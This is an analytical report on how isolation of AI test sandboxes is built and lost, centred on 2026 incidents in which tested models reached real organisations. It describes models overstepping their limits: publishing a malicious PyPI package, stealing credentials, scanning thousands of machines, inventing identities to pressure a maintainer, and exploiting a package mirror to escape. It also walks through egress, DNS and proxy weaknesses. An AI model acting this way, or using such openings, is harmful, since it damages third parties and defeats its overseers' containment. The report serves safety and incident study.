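# Configuration drift and the isolation of AI systems during dangerous capability tests

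## How a test sandbox is isolated and how isolation is lost

A dangerous capability test evaluates whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialised firms run them too. In a cyber test, the model usually works as an agent, which means it gets a task, issues commands to a computer, reads the results and issues further commands, sometimes for many hours. Each attempt is called an agentic run. A common task is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an attack on a made-up company from affecting a real one.

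A sandbox's isolation depends mostly on configuration, such as settings in files, firewall rules and cloud account permissions. Configuration drift occurs when these settings change over time until they no longer match the documented ones. Drift can create an opening in a sandbox that was once closed, but an opening can also exist from the start. An agent that finds one can use it in either case.

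### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers add protections to a released model. Classifiers, which are separate programs, screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and monitoring catches some of what they miss. A test with these protections in place would largely measure the protections, and the developer needs to know what the model can do without them to decide how strong they must be. OpenAI gives this reason for running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, without the production classifiers. The explanation appears in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its models left a test sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that the practice is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately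 contained".

After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the commercial product's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic likewise concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. When such protections are removed for testing, containment depends partly on the model's training but mostly on the sandbox. Training is a weak safeguard here because the task itself tells the model to attack, and a model that believes everything within reach is simulated has little reason to hold back.

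### The layers of a sandbox

In August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a set of tools that shows how sandboxes are usually built. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plug-ins for Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for running evaluations. The Docker Compose plug-in starts one or more containers, usually on a single machine. The Kubernetes plug-in manages containers across a cluster of machines, and the Proxmox plug-in runs virtual machines for the riskiest tests. AISI grades isolation on three axes: tooling (what the model may call), host (whether it can break out onto the underlying machine) and network (what it can contact). A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, the cyber tests in AISI's *Incident Report* of 2026 ran in virtual machines, which isolate the host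 well, but internet access was deliberately left open.

The innermost layer is the container or virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, isolates from the rest. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw or an excess privilege can give the agent control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, offers both on Hawk, its platform for running tests, along with gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel and handles the container's requests. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, none of the hardened options gives a sandbox access to a graphics processor, so a test that needs one must run in an ordinary container or cannot run.

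The separation between a sandbox and its host also protects network isolation, because whoever controls the host may control the network rules it applies to its guests. In March 2026 AISI published a benchmark of 18 escape scenarios, each with the container inside a hardened virtual machine so that a successful escape did no harm. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that models frequently escaped containers with common faults such as excess privileges, but none solved the hardest scenarios. By July, one of OpenAI's agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox.

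A container without a network interface, the real or virtual card through which packets enter and leave, cannot open a connection to another machine. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the current manual for this part of Inspect, shows that the configuration Inspect generates by default leaves out this interface. Many cyber tests need one because the agent has to attack a simulated machine over a network. For those tests, Docker Compose can create an internal network that carries traffic only between the test's containers.

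A route table directs packets that leave the interface by listing the next stop for each range of addresses. If the table has no route to the internet, packets addressed there cannot reach it. Sandboxes often share this routing layer. In the Kubernetes deployments that METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes, all permitted outbound traffic leaves through a common gateway with a shared public address. A mistake at a shared gateway can affect every sandbox behind it.

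Firewall rules then decide which packets may pass, by address, port or protocol. Any rule or device that limits outbound connections from the sandbox is an egress control. The safest policy is default deny, which blocks every connection except those on an explicit list, called the allowlist. ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* explains that Kubernetes allows all traffic until somebody creates a network policy, and that the first policy for a direction of traffic switches that direction to default deny. METR supplies such policies for every sandbox on its Kubernetes platform. By default, a sandbox there can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers in its own test.

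Name resolution, the lookup that turns a domain name into a numerical address, needs its own controls because an unfiltered lookup can reach an outside server even when the firewall would block the connection that follows. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox product whose internal resolver applies the network policy to lookups too. METR's strictest virtual machines go further by having the host answer each lookup with a placeholder, so the sandbox never receives a real address.

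The model runs on servers outside the sandbox, so a program has to carry its commands in and the results out. Inspect does this from outside, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model. METR also uses a trusted program outside the sandbox to make every call to the model, and the sandbox holds neither the key nor the address needed to call it. Other agents are complete programs that run inside the sandbox and call the model from there, so they need a proxy that accepts requests for the model's interface and forwards them.

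AISI tried that second arrangement with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It blocked all external access except through internal proxies to language models, then asked the agent to find out where it was. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute from domain names in network settings and certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the name-resolution settings. AISI then added a proxy layer to hide its internal addresses. The agent bypassed this layer and connected directly to external services, which a proxy can't prevent unless the routes and firewall rules block every other way out.

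Some tools bypass the sandbox's network. A web search run on the model provider's servers can reach the whole internet regardless of what the sandbox's firewall blocks, and METR advises testers to treat turning on such a search as granting network access.

Cloud permissions form the layer behind the network. An agent with enough permissions can change the outer layers without having to find a flaw in them. In the OpenAI case, agents that had obtained cloud credentials created new public entry points into the company's research network. A machine in Amazon's cloud can get temporary credentials from the metadata service, which has a fixed internal address, so METR blocks that address for every sandbox on its Kubernetes platform.

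The last element is the prompt, which tells the model what is in scope. It can't block any action, but it influences what the model tries. Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left it open, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. When the models reached real companies, they at first took them for part of the exercise. A false statement in the prompt can be worse than no statement because it weakens the model's ability to judge that a target is real, which is the one safeguard that might still work after the technical barriers have failed.

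### Declared state, actual state and the isolation requirement

Operators write many of these settings as infrastructure as code, which means files that software uses to build servers, networks and access rules. A Compose file, for example, lists a test's containers and how they connect. The declared state is the configuration that operators have written down and believe is in force. The actual state is the configuration in force on the running system. Software builds the actual state from the files and fills in whatever they leave out.

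Errors often arise when a platform fills in omitted settings with its own defaults. Inspect generates a Compose file with the network off when a task has no container configuration of its own. If the task's author then supplies a custom file, perhaps only to set a memory limit, it replaces the entire generated file, including the line that turned the network off. Docker then applies its own default, which is a network with outbound internet access. On METR's Kubernetes platform, the same file produces a sandbox with no internet access, because that platform treats an omitted network setting as no access. Checking the file on one system therefore doesn't establish how it will behave on the other. Commercial defaults also differ. Docker's sandbox product blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows them, while E2B, a provider of cloud sandboxes, gives each sandbox internet access unless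 the customer turns it off.

The isolation requirement therefore has to refer to the actual state, and it has to cover the whole run. Let A be the set of systems outside the sandbox that the operators intend it to contact, and let R(t) be the set that it can in fact reach at time t. A run of length T is isolated if

R(t) ⊆ A for every t from 0 to T.

For a completely sealed test, A is empty. R(t) includes systems that the sandbox can reach through other machines. For example, a package server with internet access gives an agent a path to the internet if the agent can make the server fetch arbitrary pages. The members of A are particular systems, not names or addresses. If a domain on the allowlist changes hands, the rule stays the same, but the sandbox can now reach a system it should not.

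A check at launch establishes only that R(0) ⊆ A. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that security guarantees do not hold indefinitely, because production systems change quickly and gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Even the launch check is often partial. METR tells its users to read the generated network rules before a sensitive run, which checks the declared state, and notes that Hawk does not yet probe the sandbox itself for openings.

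### Four ways isolation fails

The requirement can fail in four ways, and the incidents, measurements and studies in the following sections sort into them.

- Initial misconfiguration: the declared or actual state fails to isolate the sandbox from the outset. Example: a custom Compose file omits the line that turns the network off.
- Configuration drift: a change over time makes the actual state differ from the declared state. Example: an engineer opens a firewall rule by hand to fix a failed download and forgets to close it.
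- External change: something outside the sandbox changes and makes unchanged settings unsafe. Example: a stranger registers the domain name that a scenario uses for its fictional target.
- Break-in: the agent breaks into the sandbox software or into a permitted component, a service that the sandbox may contact. Example: OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in the internal mirror that supplied their software packages.

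These causes of lost isolation need different remedies. A good test at launch finds an initial misconfiguration but not drift that happens an hour later. Comparing the sandbox's actual state with its declared state finds drift but misses errors in the declared state itself. Neither method finds an unknown flaw in a package mirror that is configured as intended.

Real cases do not always fit one class. AISI's manual warns that an agent with write access to a directory on the host could rewrite the Compose file there and give later runs more privileges. This begins as a break-in, but in the next run it is an initial misconfiguration, and the declared and actual states match. (Inspect now blocks such write access unless the author explicitly allows it.) Image tags can also make a case hard to classify. A tag is a label for a stored container image, and the publisher can move it to a newer image,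 so a sandbox rebuilt from an unchanged file may contain different software. If the new software weakens the isolation, the cause is an external change, but it will look like drift to an operator who checks only the running container.

The public record can also be too thin to show whether a sandbox drifted or was misconfigured from the start. Anthropic traced its open internet path to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that access was "unintentionally made available". OpenAI reports a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models. None of these accounts shows that the affected sandboxes were ever sealed, so initial misconfiguration is the more natural reading and drift remains unproven. AISI's July tests fall outside the four classes because the declared state never required isolation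 from the internet, so isolation did not fail. The institute had deliberately granted access, and the agents used it for things nobody had sanctioned.

### Long runs and repeated runs

A longer run leaves more time for a setting to change. Inspect gives each attempt its own sandbox, so a fault that develops in one container normally disappears with it. Shared layers such as route tables, firewalls, package mirrors and cloud permissions persist from one run to the next, and staff may change them for reasons unrelated to the test.

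OpenAI found that its models were more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they could work on a task. Hard tasks also made probing more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package mirror. In AISI's escape benchmark, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget. A model is therefore most likely to find a flaw in the sandbox during tests that use hard problems and a generous budget to bring out its full ability.

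Repetition multiplies the attempts. If an opening exists and each run finds it independently with probability p, then n runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a p of one in 10,000, a hundred runs give about a 1 percent chance and 10,000 runs about 63 percent. Testing programmes work at that scale and beyond: Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had reached real organisations' systems. (Six in 141,006 is no estimate of p, since Anthropic gives no count of the runs in which the path stood open.)

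The formula probably understates the risk because it treats runs as independent. OpenAI's agents left each other credentials and working techniques on their message board, and in AISI's tests later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on a public website. Once one run finds an opening, later runs may not have to search for one. Running agents in parallel also makes brief mistakes more serious. If a firewall rule is left open for ten minutes while 300 agents are working, they have a combined 50 hours of activity with a path to the internet.

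## Incident reports from AI evaluations in 2026

Irregular builds and runs cyber tests for several leading AI developers. In 2026, models from at least four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) broke into real systems from its test environments. The earliest known case went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic found these cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 for test runs in which a model had reached the internet. It halted all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. On July 27 it alerted Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations, and it published its account on July 30. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

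Other developers followed within days. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had done something similar, and OpenAI made this public on August 4. Meta's disclosure came on August 5, according to a U.S. Senate letter to the company (2026). While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. Google confirmed later that month that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test by Irregular, according to press coverage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

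| Model | Date of the run | Made public | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | September 9 | A third party's machine and one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | April or later | July 30 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | July 30 | The software registry PyPI, 15 outside machines and a security firm's database |
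| Anthropic's internal research model | June | July 30 | One company's application |
| Google's Gemini | May | September | Three companies |
| OpenAI model, not named | Not stated | August 4 | A website whose domain matched the fictional target |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | August 5 | One company, not named |

### What the models did

Anthropic has published far more than the other developers. Its four incidents consisted of seven runs, in each of which one instance of the model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. All were capture-the-flag exercises, and in each the model turned to the internet after the exercise went badly or while looking for another way to reach the flag.

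Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on the simulated target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded user records, changed some, and apparently deleted an account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. Across four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three incidents it then knew about.

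The model also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. Irregular has since confirmed that models from a few of its customers attacked this domain, and OpenAI describes a test in which the fictional target's name matched a real one. Models from more than one developer therefore probably broke into the same company's systems. Irregular says the site lacked several common security practices, which made it easy for most leading models to exploit.

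Mythos 5 caused damage through PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. A document in the exercise told employees of a fictional company to install a package that did not exist. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the simulated company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number so it could get one. It also tried to obtain money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

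PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside machines had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them, which limited the harm. But one vendor's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

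The environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model went looking for the missing machine, reached the real internet and tested whether that network was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet, and it took the machines at neighbouring addresses for other contestants' targets. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

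In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its target by giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it got into a third party's machine, collected more credentials, weakened the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

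The other developers give only outlines. OpenAI reports that its model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. By early August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. In a statement published in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta mentions a security vulnerability in a third-party service. Mann, citing unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, adds that the model changed the hacked company's internal systems. The radio station WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not disclose more about what its model did.

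### Differing accounts of the cause

The companies agree that the basic fault was internet access in tests that the developers believed were offline. The models did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

Irregular and Anthropic describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a production database, and regards the later disclosures as further reports of the same problem. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and it places the January case in another challenge within the same environment.

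Anthropic's details also suggest that the models got out by more than one route. Opus 4.7 worked in a container with direct internet access. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found inside the exercise, at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions. The research model went through the target machines, which were online, as the early Opus 4.6 had in January. If one mistake caused all this, it was probably in a layer that several scenarios shared, or in an assumption shared by the people who configured them.

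Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the issue. Irregular's account focuses on the fictional company whose name matched a real domain. That could well be a problem with a single scenario, but the coincidence cannot explain the package on PyPI or the attack on neighbouring machines. Irregular also says that most of the problems it found came from internet access controls, which is closer to Anthropic's description than to a fault in a single scenario.

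Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" could also mean that the two companies had different ideas of whether a scenario was supposed to be online. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential to some realistic tests, so it may have put some of its scenarios online on purpose. If its engineers had documented a scenario as online while Anthropic's staff wrote a prompt for an offline one, there would have been two declared states, and the actual state would have matched Irregular's. A tool that compared the running system with Irregular's files would have found no discrepancy.

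Irregular calls the access unintentional, and Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Both statements count against this reading. But the first lesson on Irregular's list is to document each challenge's set-up and agree on it with the customer, which would be an odd first remedy if the only cause were an engineer's mistake in a firewall rule.

Google's case occurred in Irregular's tests in May, between two dates on which Anthropic's models found an open route. The coverage that Willison quotes links it to the earlier incidents through Irregular's involvement, but this does not establish that the same misconfiguration caused it.

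### Whether the settings drifted

Drift during a run is an unlikely explanation, because the early Opus 4.6 used the same route in January that the research model used in June. A temporary change to a setting would be unlikely to recur in the same form five months later, so the opening looks like a standing fault. Mann's sources also blame an error in the set-up of the sandbox. On this evidence, initial misconfiguration is the best classification.

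It is not certain whether configuration drift caused the access, because no company has said when the access was first enabled. If somebody opened a route in 2025 and forgot about it, the sandbox would by January have looked exactly like one that had never been sealed. An investigator would need a record of earlier settings or the result of an earlier connection test to tell the two apart, and neither is public.

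Anthropic's report describes two changes that happened during runs, neither of which opened a path to the internet. The early Opus 4.6 changed its target's network address, so the running system no longer matched the intended one. This is drift in the strict sense, caused by the agent. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours because of its configured time limit, which nobody had matched to the length of the run, so this was not drift. Both changes left the model with a task it could not complete and an open path it had not yet used. A check at launch would have found the path but neither of the changes.

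Much about the network remains unknown. Anthropic said in July that careful validation of every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It did not say what validation had taken place. Twenty-two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked in a letter on August 10 whether the company had verified the integrity of Irregular's environment. Greg Casar, who led the letter, found Anthropic's reply insufficient. In a follow-up on September 2, Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone at either company had seen unusual outbound traffic before July 23.

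Transcripts record a model's commands and the responses it received, so they can show that a connection succeeded. But they seldom show which rule allowed the connection or when someone last changed that rule, and both matter for the diagnosis. Anthropic's September report analyses the models' conduct in great detail but devotes only a few sentences to the misconfiguration.

### Fictional names that become real

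The invented company name that matched a real domain illustrates how a test can become unsafe while its settings stay the same. Irregular normally checks that no real company or website uses a name it invents for a scenario, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. Irregular attributes this to a human oversight at the design stage, so the incident itself was another initial error.

Irregular concluded from the incident that a domain name that is free when engineers design a test may belong to somebody by the time a model takes the test, so the firm wants to review its scenarios before each run. This is the clearest case of external change in the public record, although it is a risk Irregular foresees and not what happened in 2026. Comparing declared and actual state cannot detect such a change, because both stay the same.

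Registering the target's domain changes what an agent can reach only if the sandbox already has an unnoticed opening to the public internet. In a sealed sandbox, a request for the domain fails or reaches the simulated target, whoever owns the real domain. In a sandbox with an opening, the lookup fails while the domain is unregistered, and the fault may do no harm for months. After someone registers the domain, the same lookup leads to a stranger's server with the name of the company the agent was instructed to attack.

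Irregular had given the models the simulated target's addresses as well as its name, and in the vast majority of runs the models kept to those addresses. In the few runs where they did not, they usually strayed late, often after hundreds of turns. A short trial run could therefore have shown no sign of the conflict.

PyPI has the same weakness as the domain name system, because anyone with an account can claim an unregistered name. The scenario's documents named a package that nobody had registered, and the tested model claimed the name. Anthropic is unsure whether the scenario's designers intended the missing package as part of the solution. Either way, an unclaimed name in a public registry is safe to use in a scenario only while the sandbox cannot reach that registry.

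There is little time for such reviews because Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an assessment, which involves at least thousands of simulations across several models. A search for new domains could be automated, but judging whether a similar name might mislead a model is harder. In one case Irregular describes, a model visited a site with an only somewhat similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted there publicly.

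### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and a model is misaligned when it acts in ways its developers would not want. Anthropic's reasons were that the models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access and had described the real systems as part of the exercise for most of each run. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

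The members of Congress challenged this in their August letter. The evidence for the models' beliefs appeared to be their written reasoning, and Anthropic had found in earlier research that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had tested the stated beliefs in any other way.

On September 9 Anthropic changed its assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers edited what the model had just seen in a transcript and ran it again from that point to see whether it would act differently.

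The results were worst for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1 percent of its actions. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not read the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access.

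Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the registry was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent, which the false assurance does not explain. The model abandoned the original route in every rerun only when it was told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

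The resampling weakened the favourable reading of the research model's behaviour from July. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. But when told it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target dead.

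When Anthropic interrupted Opus 4.7 at various points to ask, it answered 89 percent of the time that the company was real, and 75 percent of the time that it had permission to access the system. The first answer is hard to reconcile with Irregular's general explanation that models believed they were in simulated environments. The model reasoned that the site must be in scope because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

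These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns start partway through a run, so some of the harmful behaviour may only continue what was already in the transcript. Other language models graded many of the results, and Anthropic is assessing its own products. It treats its readings of the models' internal activity as weak evidence. It also notes that the models stayed within the task, did not try to hide what they did and in some cases tried to stop. Irregular, which has its own reputation to protect, does not think the domain incident reveals anything notable about any particular model.

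Still, the later assessment is better supported than the first, because it draws on tests of what the models do when the evidence changes. It does not change the finding that there was an operational failure, and Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open path made real harm possible, and the models' conduct determined how much harm occurred.

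The experiments also suggest that an instruction at the start of a prompt is a poor substitute for blocking internet access, at least with Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. When it later inserted such a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if three turns had passed. The actual runs lasted well over a thousand actions, so most of them would have come long after an instruction at the start.

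Newer models behave better but still need to be isolated. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The true rates may be lower, since the software running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that this environment was simulated.

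Anthropic agreed with METR in September on an investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its results by early December 2026, so independent findings are still missing. METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report and so cannot serve as an independent account of what happened in Irregular's environments.

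### Incidents with other causes

In the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the models behaved much as they had in the Irregular cases, but the cause was different because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI found that agents took 19 separate actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

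AISI intended the open access, so a better configuration check would not have prevented this. The institute had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The AISI case also suggests that defining the scope only partially is not enough. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. As in three of Anthropic's four incidents, agents went outside after the intended route had failed or seemed closed. AISI cautions that this cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way even though it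 had everything it needed to solve the task.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which METR investigated, was a break-in through a previously unknown flaw. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to the METR report reposted by beSpacific (2026). They focused on the models' behaviour between July 7 and 13 and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so their investigation was not an audit of how the sandbox had been configured and maintained.

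### How much case reports can establish

The incident reports show that an unsealed test environment can stay in use for months without the tester, its customers or the victims noticing. They also record the order of events inside a run, which a survey of settings could not. Mythos 5, for example, reached the internet at about its 30th action and published its package at about its 1,400th. For most of that run, the isolation had already failed but outsiders had not yet been harmed.

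The incident reports give little indication of how often such failures occur. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found incidents in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Most of this difference probably reflects what each organisation counted. AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, and all of its runs had internet access. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems, and nobody has said what share of its runs had an open path to the internet.

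The number of known cases also depends on which companies searched and how thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and the company then screened about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity. OpenAI and Meta have published nothing comparable about their searches for cases in Irregular's environments. The day after its September report, Anthropic corrected the number of systems that the research model had broken into from several to one.

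The most important gap in the incident reports is the absence of sandboxes that were open to the internet but had no incident. An agent that solves its task by the intended route has no reason to try the internet, so its transcript may not show that the internet was reachable. Incident reports therefore cannot be used to estimate how many test environments are misconfigured today, or how many were once sealed and have since drifted. Those estimates require checking the settings directly, including on systems where nothing has gone wrong.

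## Field measurements of misconfigured clouds and outbound filters

Several research groups have directly checked the settings of deployed cloud storage, company firewalls, routers and servers, whether or not anything had gone wrong. None of these studies covered AI test sandboxes. The largest studies cover storage and inbound connections, because researchers can test both from anywhere on the internet. Good measurements of outbound filtering are scarce, since they require either a machine behind the filter or a copy of its rules, which companies keep confidential. Good measurements of drift are even scarcer, because they require repeated checks of the same system against a record of its intended configuration.

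### Open storage buckets

A storage bucket holds files in a cloud service such as Amazon S3, and its owner decides who may list, read or write them. New S3 buckets are private, so a bucket is public only if somebody has opened it. To find out how often this happens, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, collected about 8.8 million possible bucket names from dictionary words, web pages and records of past domain lookups. Of these names, 240,461 belonged to existing buckets. Anyone could list the files in 14.2 percent of the buckets, read at least some files in 11.4 percent and write new files to 2.7 percent. (The paper's introduction gives lower figures of 11.0 percent for listing and 2.3 percent for writing.)

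Some owners had opened their buckets on purpose, for example to serve images on a website. A bucket that any stranger can write to is more likely to be a mistake. The researchers could identify writable buckets only by trying to write a harmless file to them. This test measured each bucket's actual state, but the researchers had no access to the declared state, so they could not tell which openings the owners had intended. A scan of 100,000 buckets by the security firm HTTPCS gave similar results. Security Boulevard's *New Study Shows 20% of Public AWS S3 Buckets are Writable* (2018) reports that 10 percent were public and a fifth of those were writable.

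Guessing names from dictionary words finds mostly storage buckets with short, simple names. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) trained name generators on real bucket names and combined the results with other sources to find 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. They found that vulnerable buckets tend to have more complicated names, and that the earlier method had underestimated the number of misconfigured buckets by a factor of up to 5.8. About 173,000 buckets had publicly listable files. The paper gives this share as 13 percent, but 173,000 is 8 percent of 2.1 million. Roughly a tenth of the public buckets contained files whose names suggested sensitive data, such as private keys or database copies.

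The researchers could also read the list of permissions for some buckets. Among public Amazon buckets with a readable list, 13 percent let anyone write or delete files, compared with 6 percent at Google. These shares may be higher than those for buckets in general, because an owner who leaves the permission list open may be careless about other settings too.

They also found that about 5 percent of the private Amazon buckets with a readable permissions list, 636 in all, let anyone change the permissions. These buckets would have passed a check of whether outsiders could read the files, but an outsider could have made them public at any time. A sandbox has the same weakness if its firewall blocks every connection but the agent can edit the firewall's rules.

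Surveys that count whole organisations or deployments produce much higher figures. Accurics, a company that sells security products to software developers, found misconfigured storage in 93 percent of the cloud deployments it analysed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Studies find epidemic of human errors threatens cloud security* (2020). Accurics benefits from alarming numbers, but this one is compatible with the academic results. If 11.4 percent of buckets are readable and the errors are independent, a deployment with 22 buckets has a 93 percent chance of containing at least one readable bucket. A sandbox can likewise have many possible ways out, and an agent needs only one to be open.

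### Who changes the settings

Studies of support records show what kinds of configuration mistakes people make. Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, examined 546 errors, 309 from customers of a commercial storage system and the rest from four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70 to 85.5 percent were mistakes in setting parameters. Between 22 and 57 percent involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on other machines. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that configuration problems made up 27 percent of all support cases at a large American storage company.

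Samples drawn from support records probably contain too few of the errors that a sandbox operator should worry about most. Customers contact support when something stops working, and a setting that allows too much rarely stops anything from working. Similarly, in a sandbox, a firewall rule that blocks a package the test needs will make the run fail, and somebody will investigate. If a rule leaves a route to the internet open, the run continues and nobody has a reason to complain.

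The best evidence on changes made after deployment comes from interviews. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about why engineers change settings without updating the files that define them. The paper describes three common situations. During an incident, engineers make an emergency fix by the fastest route. When they tune performance, they try many values and don't want to write and deploy code for each one. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging or tracing. In each case, drift results if nobody copies the change back into the files. The paper doesn't report how many people were interviewed or how often each situation occurs.

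All three could easily occur in a testing programme. For example, an engineer might try several network settings for a new scenario or connect a logging service to find out why an agent is stuck. These changes would be reasonable at the time but could remain in place after they are no longer needed.

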